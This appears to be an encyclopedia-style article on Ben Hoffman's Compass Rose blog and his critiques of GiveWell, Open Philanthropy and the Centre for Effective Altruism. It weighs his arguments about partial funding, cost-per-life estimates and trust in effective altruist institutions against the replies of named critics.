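# Compass Rose: Ben Hoffman's criticism of effective altruist and AI-safety institutions

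## The blog, its author and the organisations it writes about

Compass Rose is the personal blog of Benjamin Ross Hoffman, who once worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its best-known essays, from 2016 to 2020, criticise the institutions of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with money or work. Hoffman argues that GiveWell, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the AI laboratory OpenAI asked for more trust than their results justified.

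Hoffman was publishing on the blog by 2016. Some of his essays on effective altruism also appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. He posts as Benquo on LessWrong, the forum at the centre of the rationalist community. That community consists of the writers, readers and organisations that grew up around LessWrong and its interest in clear reasoning. Many of them also worry about advanced AI, and many take part in effective altruism, so Hoffman's critical essays reached the people whose institutions he criticised.

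Hoffman's LessWrong posts do not reliably show how much he writes. His account there, Benquo, lists twenty posts between March 2020 and July 2025, eighteen of which link back to the blog. He posted eight within three days in April 2022, then none until January 2025, when he posted seven in a month. During that gap he published *Parkinson's Law and the Ideology of Statistics* (2022) on the blog, in June 2022. He brought it to LessWrong two and a half years later, where it scored higher than anything else on the list. The essay starts from a World Bank project in Lesotho. After a LessWrong commenter questioned the story, Hoffman added a note at the top warning that the project may not have happened as described.

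Hoffman still writes on Compass Rose in 2026, mostly about other subjects. His 2025 posts discuss guilt, inequality, factions and forms of government, and the one with language models in its title is about using them to learn languages. A more recent post, *Does Hebrew Have Verbs?*, discusses Spinoza's claim that nearly all Hebrew words are nouns.

### Hoffman's standing as a critic

In the last part of his six-part 2016 series, *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism*, Hoffman disclosed his ties to the organisations he had been criticising. He had worked at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy for a year and left on good terms. He had friends there and at organisations that had received money through them, and he thought it plausible that one of those organisations would employ him in future. Such ties give a critic more reason to soften his criticism than to make it harsher, though the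 account of the departure is Hoffman's own.

Hoffman also told readers that only the quotations from official publications represent the views of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and that the rest of the series is his inference from those publications and from the public record of what the two organisations did. His year on the staff helps explain why he knew where to look, but it is not evidence for his conclusions, and a reader can check most of the argument without relying on it.

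Hoffman wrote that GiveWell was probably more honest than most people he knew, and he did not accuse its staff of bad faith. As an example, he cited how GiveWell responded after engaging in astroturfing (promoting something while posing as an unconnected admirer) early in its history. It published a page of its mistakes and adopted a strict disclosure policy. He added that he could not have written the critique without the documents GiveWell chose to publish. When someone summed up an earlier post of his as advice to stop treating GiveWell's word as gospel, he objected that he meant donors should read what GiveWell actually says, including its caveats, and judge it for themselves. In his view, donors too busy to do so may reasonably follow a recommendation they trust, as long as they give that as their reason and do not make up a more respectable one.

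He expected some of the most serious responses to come from GiveWell. A GiveWell employee replied under the post, thanking him for a "long and thoughtful critique". She said that she had not had time to review all of it and asked for a specific question to start from.

### Who advised whom, and whose money it was

Most of the money Hoffman writes about belonged to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, planned to eventually give away about ten billion dollars, wherever it would do the most good. Moskovitz and Tuna had come across GiveWell through Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about the duty to give inspired much of effective altruism.

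Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to advise ordinary donors. It publishes a short list of top charities with estimates of their cost-effectiveness. For many of them, the main estimate is the cost per life saved, meaning the donation needed to prevent one death. GiveWell also estimates how much more money each charity could use well, which it calls "room for more funding". Both figures suited an adviser whose readers gave modest sums, but Good Ventures operated on a larger scale. By 2016 it had more than enough money to fill the top charities' entire funding gap. It took GiveWell's advice on how much of that gap to fill, while GiveWell continued to advise the public about the same charities.

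Open Philanthropy, which Hoffman calls by its older name, the Open Philanthropy Project, grew out of GiveWell Labs, a branch of GiveWell that looked for good uses of money beyond GiveWell's list of proven charities. Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, which recommended grants for Good Ventures to make in fields such as scientific research and the prevention of global catastrophes. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy overlapped so much that Hoffman wrote their names with a slash between them when he described his old job. Much the same people were therefore telling the public where to give, telling Good Ventures how much to give to the same charities, and developing another use for the money Good Ventures held back.

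Hoffman saw a conflict of interest in this and proposed two ways to address it. GiveWell could recommend charities using its own judgment and leave Good Ventures's interests to somebody else. Or it could become a department of Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy and clearly warn outside donors whose interests it served.

Another difficulty was that Good Ventures relied on Open Philanthropy's advice but kept the money and the final say. Hoffman compared this to a car owner who knows nothing about cars but supervises the mechanic. The owner might catch outright fraud and will certainly feel more in control, but the quality of the repair will depend mostly on the choice of mechanic. Advisers in that position learn to propose what they can get approved, which may not be what they think best. He suggested that Moskovitz and Tuna hire the staff themselves, hand over a sum unconditionally, or keep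 the money and spend it some other way. A mixture would also work if everyone knew the terms.

An obvious reply is that a donor who gives up approval also gives up a safeguard, and two people with ten billion dollars at stake might want to keep it even if it meant less candour. Hoffman accepted this in part. He thought the donors could coherently be unsure how far they trusted their advisers, and he suggested that they commit a definite amount and add to it as a track record built up. He objected to leaving the arrangement vague. Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell in June 2017, which dealt with one of the overlaps he had described.

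The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had closer ties to the movement's members than to its largest donors. It grew out of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In 2017 it launched EA Funds, which lets donors give money to a manager who chooses the grants. The first managers worked at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, so small donors who used the funds relied on many of the same people as Good Ventures did.

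Open Philanthropy also funded organisations in the rationalist community. Hoffman noted that the Singularity Institute, an early organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, had split into the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and that Open Philanthropy had made grants to both. MIRI works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and CFAR teaches methods of reasoning. In 2017 Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit and now one of the leading AI companies.

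The main organisations discussed here all still exist. GiveWell is still a charity evaluator with a short list of top charities, and Good Ventures is still Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Open Philanthropy has renamed itself Coefficient Giving and also works with other donors. CEA runs the movement's conferences and the EA Forum, and LessWrong remains the rationalists' main meeting place.

### From sympathetic critic to outsider

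Hoffman began the 2016 series because he thought existing attacks on effective altruism would not persuade anyone drawn to it. Some critics appealed to intuition and first-hand knowledge in a way that suggested careful thought was a poor way to decide. Others objected to central control and implied that comparing charitable programmes was immoral. Hoffman wanted a critique from someone who shared the movement's wish to follow evidence wherever it leads, evaluate options explicitly and consider how many people a problem affects. He chose GiveWell as the test case because it was central to the movement and unusually open about how it made decisions.

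Hoffman meant to apply the movement's own standard. People who defended GiveWell's growing money and influence, and the conflicts of interest that came with them, usually told him that these served a greater impact on the world. He argued that GiveWell should then show that its choices maximise expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by how likely each one is. GiveWell had itself warned against taking such calculations literally. Hoffman thought that was reasonable, but argued that if common sense limits the pursuit of the greatest good, then the ordinary suspicion of conflicts of interest applies to GiveWell as to anyone else. A defender could fairly answer that sensible people use rough estimates and ordinary norms together, but this does not justify appealing to impact only when the norms become inconvenient.

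He also disputed milder claims made in favour of effective altruism. The blogger Ozy had written that the movement avoids the usual failures of rich-country projects in poor countries because it is evidence-based and humble and respects the people it helps. In *Effective Altruism is not a no-brainer*, Hoffman replied that a movement cannot easily be humble while advertising outsized benefits in things as hard to measure as the course of people's lives.

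By May 2019 Hoffman no longer felt comfortable "identifying as an EA". He explained in *Totalitarian ethical systems* (Hoffman, 2019), a conversation with a friend that he published, that he was strongly aligned with effective altruism's stated goals but did not think the movement and its methods were a good way to achieve them. He compared himself to a communist under Brezhnev who had never been a Leninist, someone who keeps the professed ideal but rejects the party that governs in its name. He had also grown warier of measurement. He told his friend that judging the state of the whole world by simple metrics leads people to believe wrongly that they do not know what is good in their own surroundings.

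He took that doubt much further in the one recent post where he returns to effective altruism and AI. *Against The Concept Of Telescopic Altruism*, by Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large rationalist readership, was online by the end of March 2026 and argues against the idea that some people care about distant strangers at the expense of those around them. Hoffman replied in *Telescopes Need Good Lenses* that people can judge what would help others only to the extent that they can check their ideas against their own lives and against neighbours who will correct them. He argues that a duty not to harm holds at any distance because it requires people only to recognise the limits of their knowledge, whereas a duty to help requires them to understand the people concerned well enough to know what would help.

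Hoffman then says he would change his mind if a community organised around concern for distant people had enough children to replace itself, stayed healthy for longer than usual, and supported itself without harming others or working on projects that its members expect to destroy the world. He writes that the effective altruist and rationalist communities are the most obvious candidate, but that they fail the last condition. He says effective altruism served, and still serves, as an "intake funnel" for AI capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. He adds that this condemns the movement whether or not AI is dangerous, because its members believed that it was.

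The test is severe, and the communities Hoffman says pass it are the Amish and the Satmar, a Hasidic Jewish group. His charge about AI is easier to separate from the rest, but he gives no figures or named cases for it in this post, and assessing it would require evidence about where people drawn in by the movement went to work. In 2016 he accepted explicit evaluation and asked GiveWell to apply it consistently, but he now doubts that anyone can reliably evaluate help to strangers through institutions. A reader who rejects the later view can still accept the earlier criticism, which depends on GiveWell's own figures and standards.

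The essays on these institutions that matter most here are:

- 2016: *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism*, in six parts
- February 2017: *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*
- April 2017: *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*
- April 2017: *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*
- April 2017: *Effective altruism is self-recommending*
- May 2019: *Drowning children are rare*, also published as *A drowning child is hard to find*

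## GiveWell's funding gaps and the price of saving a life

At the end of 2015, GiveWell advised Good Ventures to fill only part of the funding gaps at its four top charities: the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes bednets; Deworm the World and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which support treatment for parasitic worms; and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people. Hoffman's six-part series examines the reasons for that advice.

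Under the method in GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), Good Ventures would give away at most 5% of its available capital that year, and each grant should do significantly more good than giving the same money to the world's poorest people. Within those limits, GiveWell recommended whichever was larger, the full cost of the "must-fund" gaps or half of all the gaps that passed this comparison with cash and suited individual donors. The must-fund gaps came to $24.9 million, mostly money the charities needed to grow or to avoid shrinking. The list of gaps that Hoffman reproduced puts the total for the second group at $88.8 million, so GiveWell recommended half of that, $44.4 million. Most of the shortfall was at AMF, which GiveWell expected to need a further $43.8 million in the coming year and for which it recommended $16.3 million.

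GiveWell was worried about the effect on other donors. If Good Ventures filled every gap, GiveWell would stop recommending these charities to the public, which could cost them tens of millions of dollars in the short run and perhaps much more later. It considered three policies:

- **Funging:** Good Ventures waits to see what individuals give and then fills whatever gap remains. Each individual donation then only saves Good Ventures money, and GiveWell did not want its advice to appeal only to people who had missed this.
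- **Matching:** Good Ventures gives a dollar for each dollar from individuals, which leaves the size of its grants to their decisions.
- **Splitting:** Good Ventures commits to a fixed share, whatever others do.

GiveWell chose splitting. It picked 50% largely to avoid basing the figure, or seeming to base it, on a forecast of individual donations. It admitted the result was far from fully satisfying and dropped the approach a year later. According to a note GiveWell has since added to the post, Good Ventures has set a budget with Open Philanthropy since 2016, and the size of the charities' funding gaps does not determine it.

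### Seven arguments for giving less

Hoffman thinks a donor should usually fund the best option available without worrying about crowding out other people, who will move to their own next-best option. By that rule, Good Ventures should have filled the gaps if the top charities beat its other uses for the money, and given nothing if they did not. Karnofsky had said his very tentative best guess was that the current charities were better than whatever Good Ventures would eventually fund with the money it kept. GiveWell therefore seemed to be advising Good Ventures to leave the better option partly unfunded.

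GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) prevented a child's death for about $3,500. Hoffman argued that if Good Ventures filled AMF's funding gap, other donors could no longer save a child at that price, and if it held back, they still could, but more children would die of malaria. There would be more deaths only to the extent that other donors left the gap open, and GiveWell expected them to give substantial sums.

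When he asked people in the movement to explain the policy, they tended to switch between incompatible reasons. He separated these into seven arguments:

1. Good Ventures can find better uses for its money than other donors can, because it will act on unconventional advice.
2. Good Ventures will later want to fund good projects that nobody else recognises, so it should not let other donors leave the popular causes entirely to it.
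3. GiveWell matters mostly for the larger sums it will influence in future, so small donors should not lose the habit of following its advice.
4. A very large foundation gets access to potential grantees who would not spend time on a smaller one.
5. GiveWell and its charities lose their independence if a single donor supplies most of the money.
6. Other donors' support is evidence that a charity is good, and crowding them out destroys that evidence.
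7. Other donors may abandon a cause early if they expect Good Ventures to take it over.

The second argument, about bargaining power, is the closest to GiveWell's own. If Good Ventures promises to fill the gaps, donors who notice can move their money to causes Good Ventures does not value, while the rest keep giving under a false impression. Hoffman compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together by cooperating but each is tempted not to. He objected that GiveWell had assumed, without checking, that other donors would shirk. Good Ventures would face the same choice every year, so it could start by filling the gaps, survey past donors about what they did next, and hold back only if they had withdrawn.

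He also disputed the 50% share. Good Ventures would spend $500 million a year if it spread $10 billion over twenty years, while other donors gave about $40 million on GiveWell's advice in 2015. A split proportional to those sums would make Good Ventures's fair share about 93%, and Hoffman thought it would stay well above 80% in a more ordinary year. The comparison favors his case, because it counts Good Ventures's whole yearly budget but only what other donors gave on GiveWell's advice. Even so, those donors' total giving would have to be more than twelve times that $40 million for an equal split to match their means.

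If two donors value the same charity but have different second choices, a cooperative arrangement would not make one of them fund it fully. Hoffman accepted this point from a commenter in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, his 2017 summary of the series. He suggested that Good Ventures give what it did not expect others to cover, then fill any gap that remained after their donations came in. This is close to the funging policy that GiveWell had rejected. Karnofsky answered that splitting was meant to approximate what Good Ventures and individual donors would have agreed to if they could have talked. He expected individual giving to grow, and thought full funding would slow that growth and be hard to reverse. These are good reasons for caution, but they support some kind of sharing better than they support an equal split.

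Hoffman thought the policy was self-defeating as a way to influence donors. People trust GiveWell because it tells them where money does the most good, and they would have less reason to trust it if it chose its advice to shape donors' habits. He thought Good Ventures would attract more donors by spending quickly and showing results. If the top charities could not absorb much more money at the advertised price, Good Ventures could afford to fill their gaps for many years. If they could absorb it, Good Ventures could pay for a visible success, such as ridding one poor country of neglected tropical diseases.

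A reader defended GiveWell in a comment on the series, arguing that most donors are bad at evaluating charities and would stop reading GiveWell's list if nothing on it needed their money. Few people would then be ready to take over when Good Ventures had spent its fortune. Hoffman replied that if these donors would not give knowing the true return on an extra dollar, GiveWell had an interest in misleading them. That return depends on whether a small donation adds to what the charity receives. Under splitting it does at first, but Hoffman cited Carl Shulman's point that a gap left open one year increases the gap GiveWell measures the next year, and Good Ventures's share grows with it. A small donor who closes part of the gap therefore saves Good Ventures some money later.

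The sixth argument, from independent validation, draws on the winner's curse. The highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who has overestimated the prize most, and a charity's only donor should worry about having made the same mistake. Hoffman accepted this for speculative grants but thought it applied poorly to the top charities, whose other donors mostly followed GiveWell. GiveWell wrote in 2016 that its recommendation explained the vast majority of AMF's funding to date. Some donors did use their own judgment, since AMF still received millions from other donors in 2013, when it was off GiveWell's list. But donations made on GiveWell's advice are only weak evidence that the advice is right. Hoffman worried more about the movement losing attention than losing money, because he had heard people treat a topic on Open Philanthropy's to-do list as though someone were already working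 on it.

### The conflict of interest and GiveWell's reply

Karnofsky later said that access and independence had played no part in the 2015 decision. Hoffman's concern, however, was independence. GiveWell had made a hard problem manageable by narrowing it to charities with strong evidence behind them, and outsiders could check how well it did this. He thought that once a single donor controlled most of the money, the staff would be tempted to weigh considerations that outsiders could not check. GiveWell had also generally avoided telling donors how much to give, but it was now telling Good Ventures how much to give.

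In the last part of the series, Hoffman asked the organisations to clarify their roles and to judge themselves as they judged charities. GiveWell tried not to recommend more money than a charity could use in the short run. By that measure, reserving Good Ventures's fortune for Open Philanthropy implied that it could use $10 billion. Hoffman wanted Open Philanthropy to estimate what its last dollar would achieve and to compare this openly with the top charities. Such a comparison could justify a reserve. If Open Philanthropy saw a 5% chance of an opportunity to spend a billion dollars averting a catastrophe, for example, it could estimate the value of keeping that money. He also suggested that it consider delegating some decisions to funders with longer records, such as the Gates Foundation, and announce sooner which investigations it had shelved.

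The summary post made a more pointed proposal, that GiveWell offer refunds to donors who felt misled. Hoffman was ready to believe that nobody had meant to deceive, but he thought partial funding had given donors the impression that money for these charities was scarcer than it was. He called this "funding gap theater."

The GiveWell employee who replied to the series said that the approach had already changed, and that Good Ventures would cap its giving to the top charities at $50 million in 2016 and fund the highest-rated gaps first. GiveWell still thought splitting was reasonable, but it now treated the question as one of budgeting. Karnofsky later explained that Open Philanthropy had also changed its estimate and now guessed, with much uncertainty, that its last dollar would do more good than the top charities. The 2015 position is no longer odd on that estimate, because a donor with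 a better use for its money can justify keeping it without a theory about other donors. But Hoffman had already asked why, in that case, Good Ventures was funding the top charities at all.

### "Drowning children are rare"

In May 2019 Hoffman applied the same reasoning to what ordinary donors should believe. *Drowning children are rare* starts from a thought experiment by Peter Singer, who asked his students to imagine passing a child drowning in a shallow pond on their way to class. To rescue the child, they would only have to get their clothes wet and miss the lesson. The students all agree that they must help, and nearly all agree that it would make no difference if the child were in another country. Singer concludes that people in rich countries are always in this position, because a small sum can save a life abroad.

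Hoffman disputed the factual premise. CEA was then telling readers that someone with a typical American income who gave a tenth of it to AMF would "probably save dozens of lives". At a price of $5,000 per life, a tenth of a $50,000 salary would save one life a year, or about forty over a career. CEA referred readers to GiveWell's analysis, although GiveWell itself had warned about such estimates.

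To see how many lives could be for sale at that price, Hoffman took the roughly 10 million people who die each year from communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional causes. He assumed that charities could prevent every one of these deaths for $5,000, which he called the most generous assumption for anyone claiming a large funding gap. He made similar estimates for malaria, and the two versions of the essay together give these figures:

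| Deaths prevented in a year | Number | Cost at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| All communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional | 10 million | $50 billion |
| A tenth of these | 1 million | $5 billion |
| All malaria | 619,800 | $3.1 billion |
| Half of malaria | 309,900 | $1.55 billion |
| A tenth of malaria | 61,980 | $310 million |

The Gates Foundation had about $50 billion, and Good Ventures had billions more. Hoffman concluded that if the low prices were accurate, these foundations were hoarding money while millions of people died. If the foundations knew better and were behaving properly, someone had greatly exaggerated the chance to save lives cheaply. Either way, he told readers to treat the figures as "marketing copy designed to control your behavior". He thought this largely destroyed the case for living frugally and giving the rest away, and advised people to spend money on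 themselves, their friends and their communities.

Hoffman was unfair to GiveWell when he wrote that it had worried about Good Ventures saving more than its "fair share" of lives. GiveWell had used the phrase for shares of a funding gap, and it had recommended paying for the must-fund gaps in full.

Hoffman substantially revised *A drowning child is hard to find* in January 2020. He made clear that the $50 billion was an annual cost and corrected the price of halving malaria deaths, which he had put at $3 billion. He dropped the sentence about destroying the case for frugal giving and relied more on a proposed experiment. If the gap was really so large, he argued, a foundation could pay to eliminate malaria deaths in one country for one year and learn the true cost of saving a life. If no charity could operate on a scale large enough to show up in the data, the gap was small enough for Good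 Ventures to fill. He also now acknowledged that large donors might think they had better uses for the money. He argued that small donors who trusted that judgment should give to the large donors, and that those who did not should also distrust the request for money.

### Testing the argument

Jeff Kaufman (2019), in *There's Lots More To Do*, replied within days that preventing these deaths is not the only way to help. Giving $1,000 to each of the billion poorest people would cost $1 trillion, far more than the foundations have. He also thought donors in rich countries should be willing to pay much more than $5,000 to save a life, and suggested a limit nearer $100,000. In 2016 Hoffman himself had described GiveDirectly's cash transfers as equivalent to saving a life for about $50,000, which is well within that limit. Kaufman's reply refutes the claim that there is already enough money, but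 it does not show that $5,000 is enough to save a life.

Alexander Gordon-Brown pointed out in comments on Hoffman's post that the comparison with the foundations' wealth sets a yearly cost of $50 billion against endowments, which are fixed sums. Preventing these deaths for a decade would cost $500 billion, and the Gates Foundation gave away only a few billion dollars a year. Hoffman answered that a foundation able to prevent nearly all these deaths could eradicate the infections, so the cost would not recur. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *There's Lots More To Do* pointed out that even rich countries have permanently eliminated few of these infections, and that measles, for example, needs continuing vaccination. The comparison therefore fails for the category as a whole. It works better for malaria, because a return of about 3% on a $50 billion endowment would cover the $1.55 billion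 a year needed to halve malaria deaths at the advertised price.

That price is a marginal cost, the cost of preventing the next death, but Hoffman applied it to every death. Charities presumably start where malaria is common and nets are cheap to deliver, so later deaths will cost more to prevent. Gordon-Brown concluded that the true total was above $50 billion and Hoffman concluded that it was below, but they were measuring different amounts. Preventing all 10 million deaths would cost more than $50 billion, but donors could spend much less than that before the price rose above $5,000 a life. Hoffman was right about how much donors could spend before the price rose, which is the amount that matters to a donor attracted by the $5,000 figure.

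But the same point weakens his experiment. To end malaria deaths in a whole country, a charity would have to reach the people who are hardest to protect, which could cost far more than $5,000 a life even if that figure is right for the next donation. One commenter on Kaufman's reply argued that AMF could not prevent every malaria death in 2020 even if someone gave it $2.3 billion, and that its failure would be little evidence about the marginal cost. The lack of such an experiment is therefore poor evidence that the foundations disbelieve the figures. If only a tenth of malaria deaths were preventable at the advertised price, the gap would still be $310 million a year, several times what individual donors were giving on GiveWell's advice when Hoffman began the series.

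In presenting a choice between hoarding and exaggeration, Hoffman also leaves out ordinary reasons for a foundation to hold back funding. The same commenter noted that Open Philanthropy also funded animal charities and work on existential risk, might not want to dominate a charity's budget, and might expect better opportunities later. The revised essay allows for such reasons, but its advice to small donors does not follow from them, because a donor may agree with Good Ventures about malaria but not about its other causes. Karnofsky made this point in 2015, saying that many donors he had spoken to were uncomfortable with some of Open Philanthropy's grants.

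One commenter thought Hoffman had a point, despite rejecting his wider conclusions. The commenter guessed that, with large funders already in the field, it takes $20,000 to $30,000 in donations to save an additional life, and was unhappy with some of the marketing of health charities. No calculation supports the figure, but the reasoning is sound. A donation's effect depends on what the large funders would have done without it, and an estimate of the cost per life saved that ignores this can mislead even if the rest of it is correct.

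This part of Hoffman's argument holds up, as does his point that the supply of lives at $5,000 each is limited. Both count against CEA's claim of "dozens of lives", which assumed that a marginal price would stay the same over a whole career. The charge that GiveWell's figures are marketing copy fails, because a marginal estimate published with warnings can be honest even when other people simplify it. These points also don't remove the case for giving, since a donor who would pay $30,000 to save a stranger's life still has reason to give.

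### The gap since 2019

Until 2019, Open Philanthropy used what it calls the "100x bar": a grant had to do at least as much good per dollar as a cash transfer through GiveDirectly, which it valued at about 100 times a dollar given to an average American. In 2019 it tentatively raised the bar to about 1,000x. *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause* explains that this was roughly Open Philanthropy's estimate for the part of the top charities' gaps that remained unfunded. By this estimate, the top charities still had unfilled gaps worth about ten times as much per dollar as cash transfers, but Open Philanthropy was now explicitly comparing its other grants with those gaps, much as Hoffman had asked in 2016.

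Elie Hassenfeld told donors in December 2021 that GiveWell was looking for ways to give away $500 million, and perhaps $1 billion or more within a few years. Its challenge was now to find organisations that could run good programmes on that scale. This fits Hoffman's view that opportunities to save lives at the advertised price are limited, but sums of this size also suggest that the funding gaps were larger than the $44.4 million dispute of 2015 might imply.

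Hoffman did not ask whether estimates of the cost per life saved count the same children repeatedly. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* (2024) considers whether such counting overstates the impact of programmes such as bednets. If a net prevents a child's death this year, and further protection prevents the same child's death next year, the two prevented deaths amount to one child saved. GiveWell's researchers could not follow the children directly, so they relied on proxies such as the later health of children discharged from hospital after severe malaria.

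The size of the gap also depends on governments, as the American cuts to foreign aid in 2025 showed. Hoffman compared the gap with the wealth of private foundations and treated public health spending as fixed. When a government stops paying for nets or malaria drugs, cheap programmes could prevent more deaths, and private donors who could once have filled the gap may no longer be able to.

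## Trust without a record of results: "Effective Altruism is self-recommending"

GiveWell's cost per life saved is a prediction that donors see before they give. In *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, Hoffman argues that nobody had checked whether such predictions came true, and that effective altruist organisations were using the trust they had gained to ask for more. He begins with an acquaintance's three-year-old, who earned stickers on a chart for eating vegetables and going to sleep on time. One morning her parent found her covering the whole chart with stickers, apparently expecting praise for how many she had.

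### From Ponzi schemes to moral credit

Hoffman uses "confidence game" to mean any arrangement in which someone holds other people's confidence and uses it to attract more investment. His main example is Bernie Madoff, who reported steady returns of about 10% a year that the fund had not earned. Most investors left their money in, so Madoff could pay the few who wanted to withdraw. The plausible returns and his apparent reluctance to take new clients helped the scheme last for decades.

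The definition does not require fraud. A speculative bubble, for instance, needs nobody to run it, because buyers' expectations are enough to keep it going. Hoffman also includes US Social Security. Its trust fund holds Treasury bonds, which are the government's promises to pay itself, so pensions depend on future taxes. He does not think this makes the programme bad or bound to fail, but he thinks the accounting hides how it works and that such accounting helps bad programmes more than good ones.

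He then applies the idea to moral credit, the trust and praise people earn for doing good. Someone who asks to run a large institution usually points to success at a smaller one, and observers who see only part of that record tend to assume there is more. An organisation can take advantage of this by making a promise, attracting money and attention with it, and then presenting that money and attention as an achievement. Hoffman compares the original trust to a loan and asks whether the borrower has repaid it or merely rolled it over. He also offers a less loaded description, a venture that depends on increasing leverage.

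### What GiveWell had checked

Hoffman called GiveWell's method an excellent way to make a prediction. GiveWell estimated a programme's effect from randomised trials, which assign treatment at random. It then checked that the charity was running the programme and worked out the cost. But when GiveWell reported its own impact, it counted visits to its website and "money moved", the donations people made on its advice. These figures measure how far people trusted GiveWell, not whether anyone's health improved.

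VillageReach, which worked on immunisation logistics in Mozambique, was GiveWell's top-rated charity in 2009, 2010 and much of 2011. GiveWell estimated that the charity could save a life for $1,000, and the recommendation brought it more than $2 million. GiveWell said on its public page that it had removed VillageReach from the list because the project had limited room for more funding. When Hoffman asked by email about a retrospective, GiveWell said this was not a priority, because it had found problems in the charity's expansion and reasons to doubt its own conclusion about the pilot. Hoffman thought few readers of the public page would guess this. GiveWell still counted the donations as money moved. He wanted GiveWell to count withdrawn recommendations as costs instead.

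GiveWell had been more open than the essay suggests. A LessWrong reader found a March 2012 GiveWell blog post that reported significant questions about the evidence from the pilot, and Hoffman agreed that people following the blog at the time would probably have seen it. He still complained that GiveWell did not repeat the correction on the pages where a later donor would look. Counting the whole sum as a cost would also be too harsh, since a charity can do less good than expected without doing harm.

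No one outside GiveWell was formally reviewing its work either. William MacAskill, who ran CEA when Hoffman wrote, had noted in 2012 that businesses learn from profit and loss but research has no such feedback, and suggested that GiveWell hire two leading development economists to review its recommendations. GiveWell stopped its external reviews in August 2013, citing their cost and the scrutiny it already received, and said it intended to resume them eventually. Almost four years later, Hoffman left readers to decide how much that assurance was worth. GiveWell has since re-examined some of its assumptions, for example in its 2024 work on whether its top charities save the same children repeatedly.

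Several readers thought GiveWell had earned trust in another way. In the EA Forum comments on *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, one argued that GiveWell publishes its reasoning, so outsiders can judge it directly. Donors could use a record of results to estimate how much good to expect, the commenter said, but good reasoning was enough to show that they would do better by following GiveWell than by choosing alone. Hoffman replied that making its work easy for others to audit did not mean GiveWell had properly audited itself, though many people seemed to assume it had. The commenter admitted never having thought to ask whether it had.

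The commenter is right that careful public reasoning is evidence of competence, and it is hard to fake. But this evidence has limits, because GiveWell also published its reasoning about VillageReach and later came to doubt the conclusion.

### The dispute over malaria data

GiveWell's case for AMF relied on trials of bednets and on evidence that AMF's nets reached people who used them. It included no direct evidence of what happened to malaria where AMF worked. AMF had shared data on malaria cases in 2016 but thought they were too poor to show trends. GiveWell did not analyse them closely and planned to stop tracking AMF's efforts to collect such data. Hoffman concluded that because the data were noisy, GiveWell had "simply stopped checking" whether the nets did anything about malaria.

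Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on statistics, objected in the comments on *Effective altruism is self-recommending* that such data were irrelevant as well as noisy. Malaria can rise after nets arrive for reasons unrelated to the nets, just as patients on a new drug may die more often because they were sicker to begin with. Researchers run randomised trials because such comparisons mislead. Since a rise in cases would not show that nets don't work, Gwern argued, the figures could not change any decision and were not worth collecting.

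Hoffman found it hard to believe that an effect large enough to show up in trials would usually disappear when nets covered whole regions. He argued that if the data were too noisy, someone should be able to show it with numbers, and he had seen no evidence that GiveWell had done the calculation. Gwern answered that correlations can easily be several times the true effect, in either direction, and that follow-up studies should not subject a proven treatment to "double jeopardy". Hoffman thought donors should want treatments to be retested in this way, because the rule against double jeopardy protects defendants from the state, and a charity spending large sums doesn't need that protection.

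Gwern is right that case counts cannot overturn the trials, and collecting more of them would not change that. With enough districts, random differences between them average out, but a wet year can raise malaria in all of them at once, and clinics that start testing more patients will record more cases even if fewer people are ill.

But besides whether nets work, GiveWell's estimate depends on how much malaria there is in the places AMF serves, whether the mosquitoes there resist the insecticide, how long the nets last, and whether someone else would have supplied them. GiveWell can't learn these things from earlier trials in other places, and can learn only some of them from checks on delivery and use. It could learn more if AMF drew lots to decide which districts received nets first, because it could then see what happens in the districts still waiting.

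GiveWell therefore had good reason to set aside the data it had, but less reason to stop looking for better data. *Money can't buy the smile on a child's face as they look*, a later and sympathetic summary of Hoffman's criticism, makes this version of the complaint. Hoffman's own wording was unfair, since GiveWell still checked that people received and used the nets, but he was right that its predictions about deaths remained untested.

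### From choosing charities to EA Funds

GiveWell originally claimed only that it chose charities better than other donors did. It advised people to give cash without conditions, because charities knew their own work best. In 2013 Karnofsky described a second approach, "active funding", in which a funder helps develop a strategy and finds partners to carry it out. This requires the funder to judge plans about as well as a charity's founder. Hoffman saw the OpenAI grant, which came with a board seat, as a third step. In his view, Open Philanthropy was claiming that it could improve an organisation's decisions before having a specific programme in mind.

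Each step required more trust and gave outsiders less to check. Hoffman did not think the latest step was unreasonable in itself, and he acknowledged that insiders might know things they could not easily explain. But he thought outsiders should wait for results before giving the same people more responsibility.

A commenter on the blog replied that nearly all the money came from Good Ventures, which could question the staff directly. The commenter compared this to a restaurant, which people first try because of its reputation but return to because of the food. Hoffman answered that diners know whether they have eaten well, whereas a donor who follows a mistaken recommendation may never find out. The commenter added that Good Ventures had spent only a small part of its fortune and could evaluate most grants within about two years, some of them against numerical predictions. This is a good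 defence of Good Ventures's trust, but small donors did not have the same access.

By then, CEA was asking small donors to trust many of the same people through EA Funds. Elie Hassenfeld ran the global health fund, Lewis Bollard the animal welfare fund, and Nick Beckstead the other two, for the long-term future and the effective altruism community. Beckstead was also a trustee of CEA, and the community fund was allowed to support CEA. CEA said it had chosen managers from GiveWell and Open Philanthropy because it respected those organisations' evaluations most and because their staff knew what Open Philanthropy planned to fund. When Hoffman and others asked why a foundation that struggled to spend its own money needed more, a CEA marketing manager said the choice of managers was a way to get a first version running.

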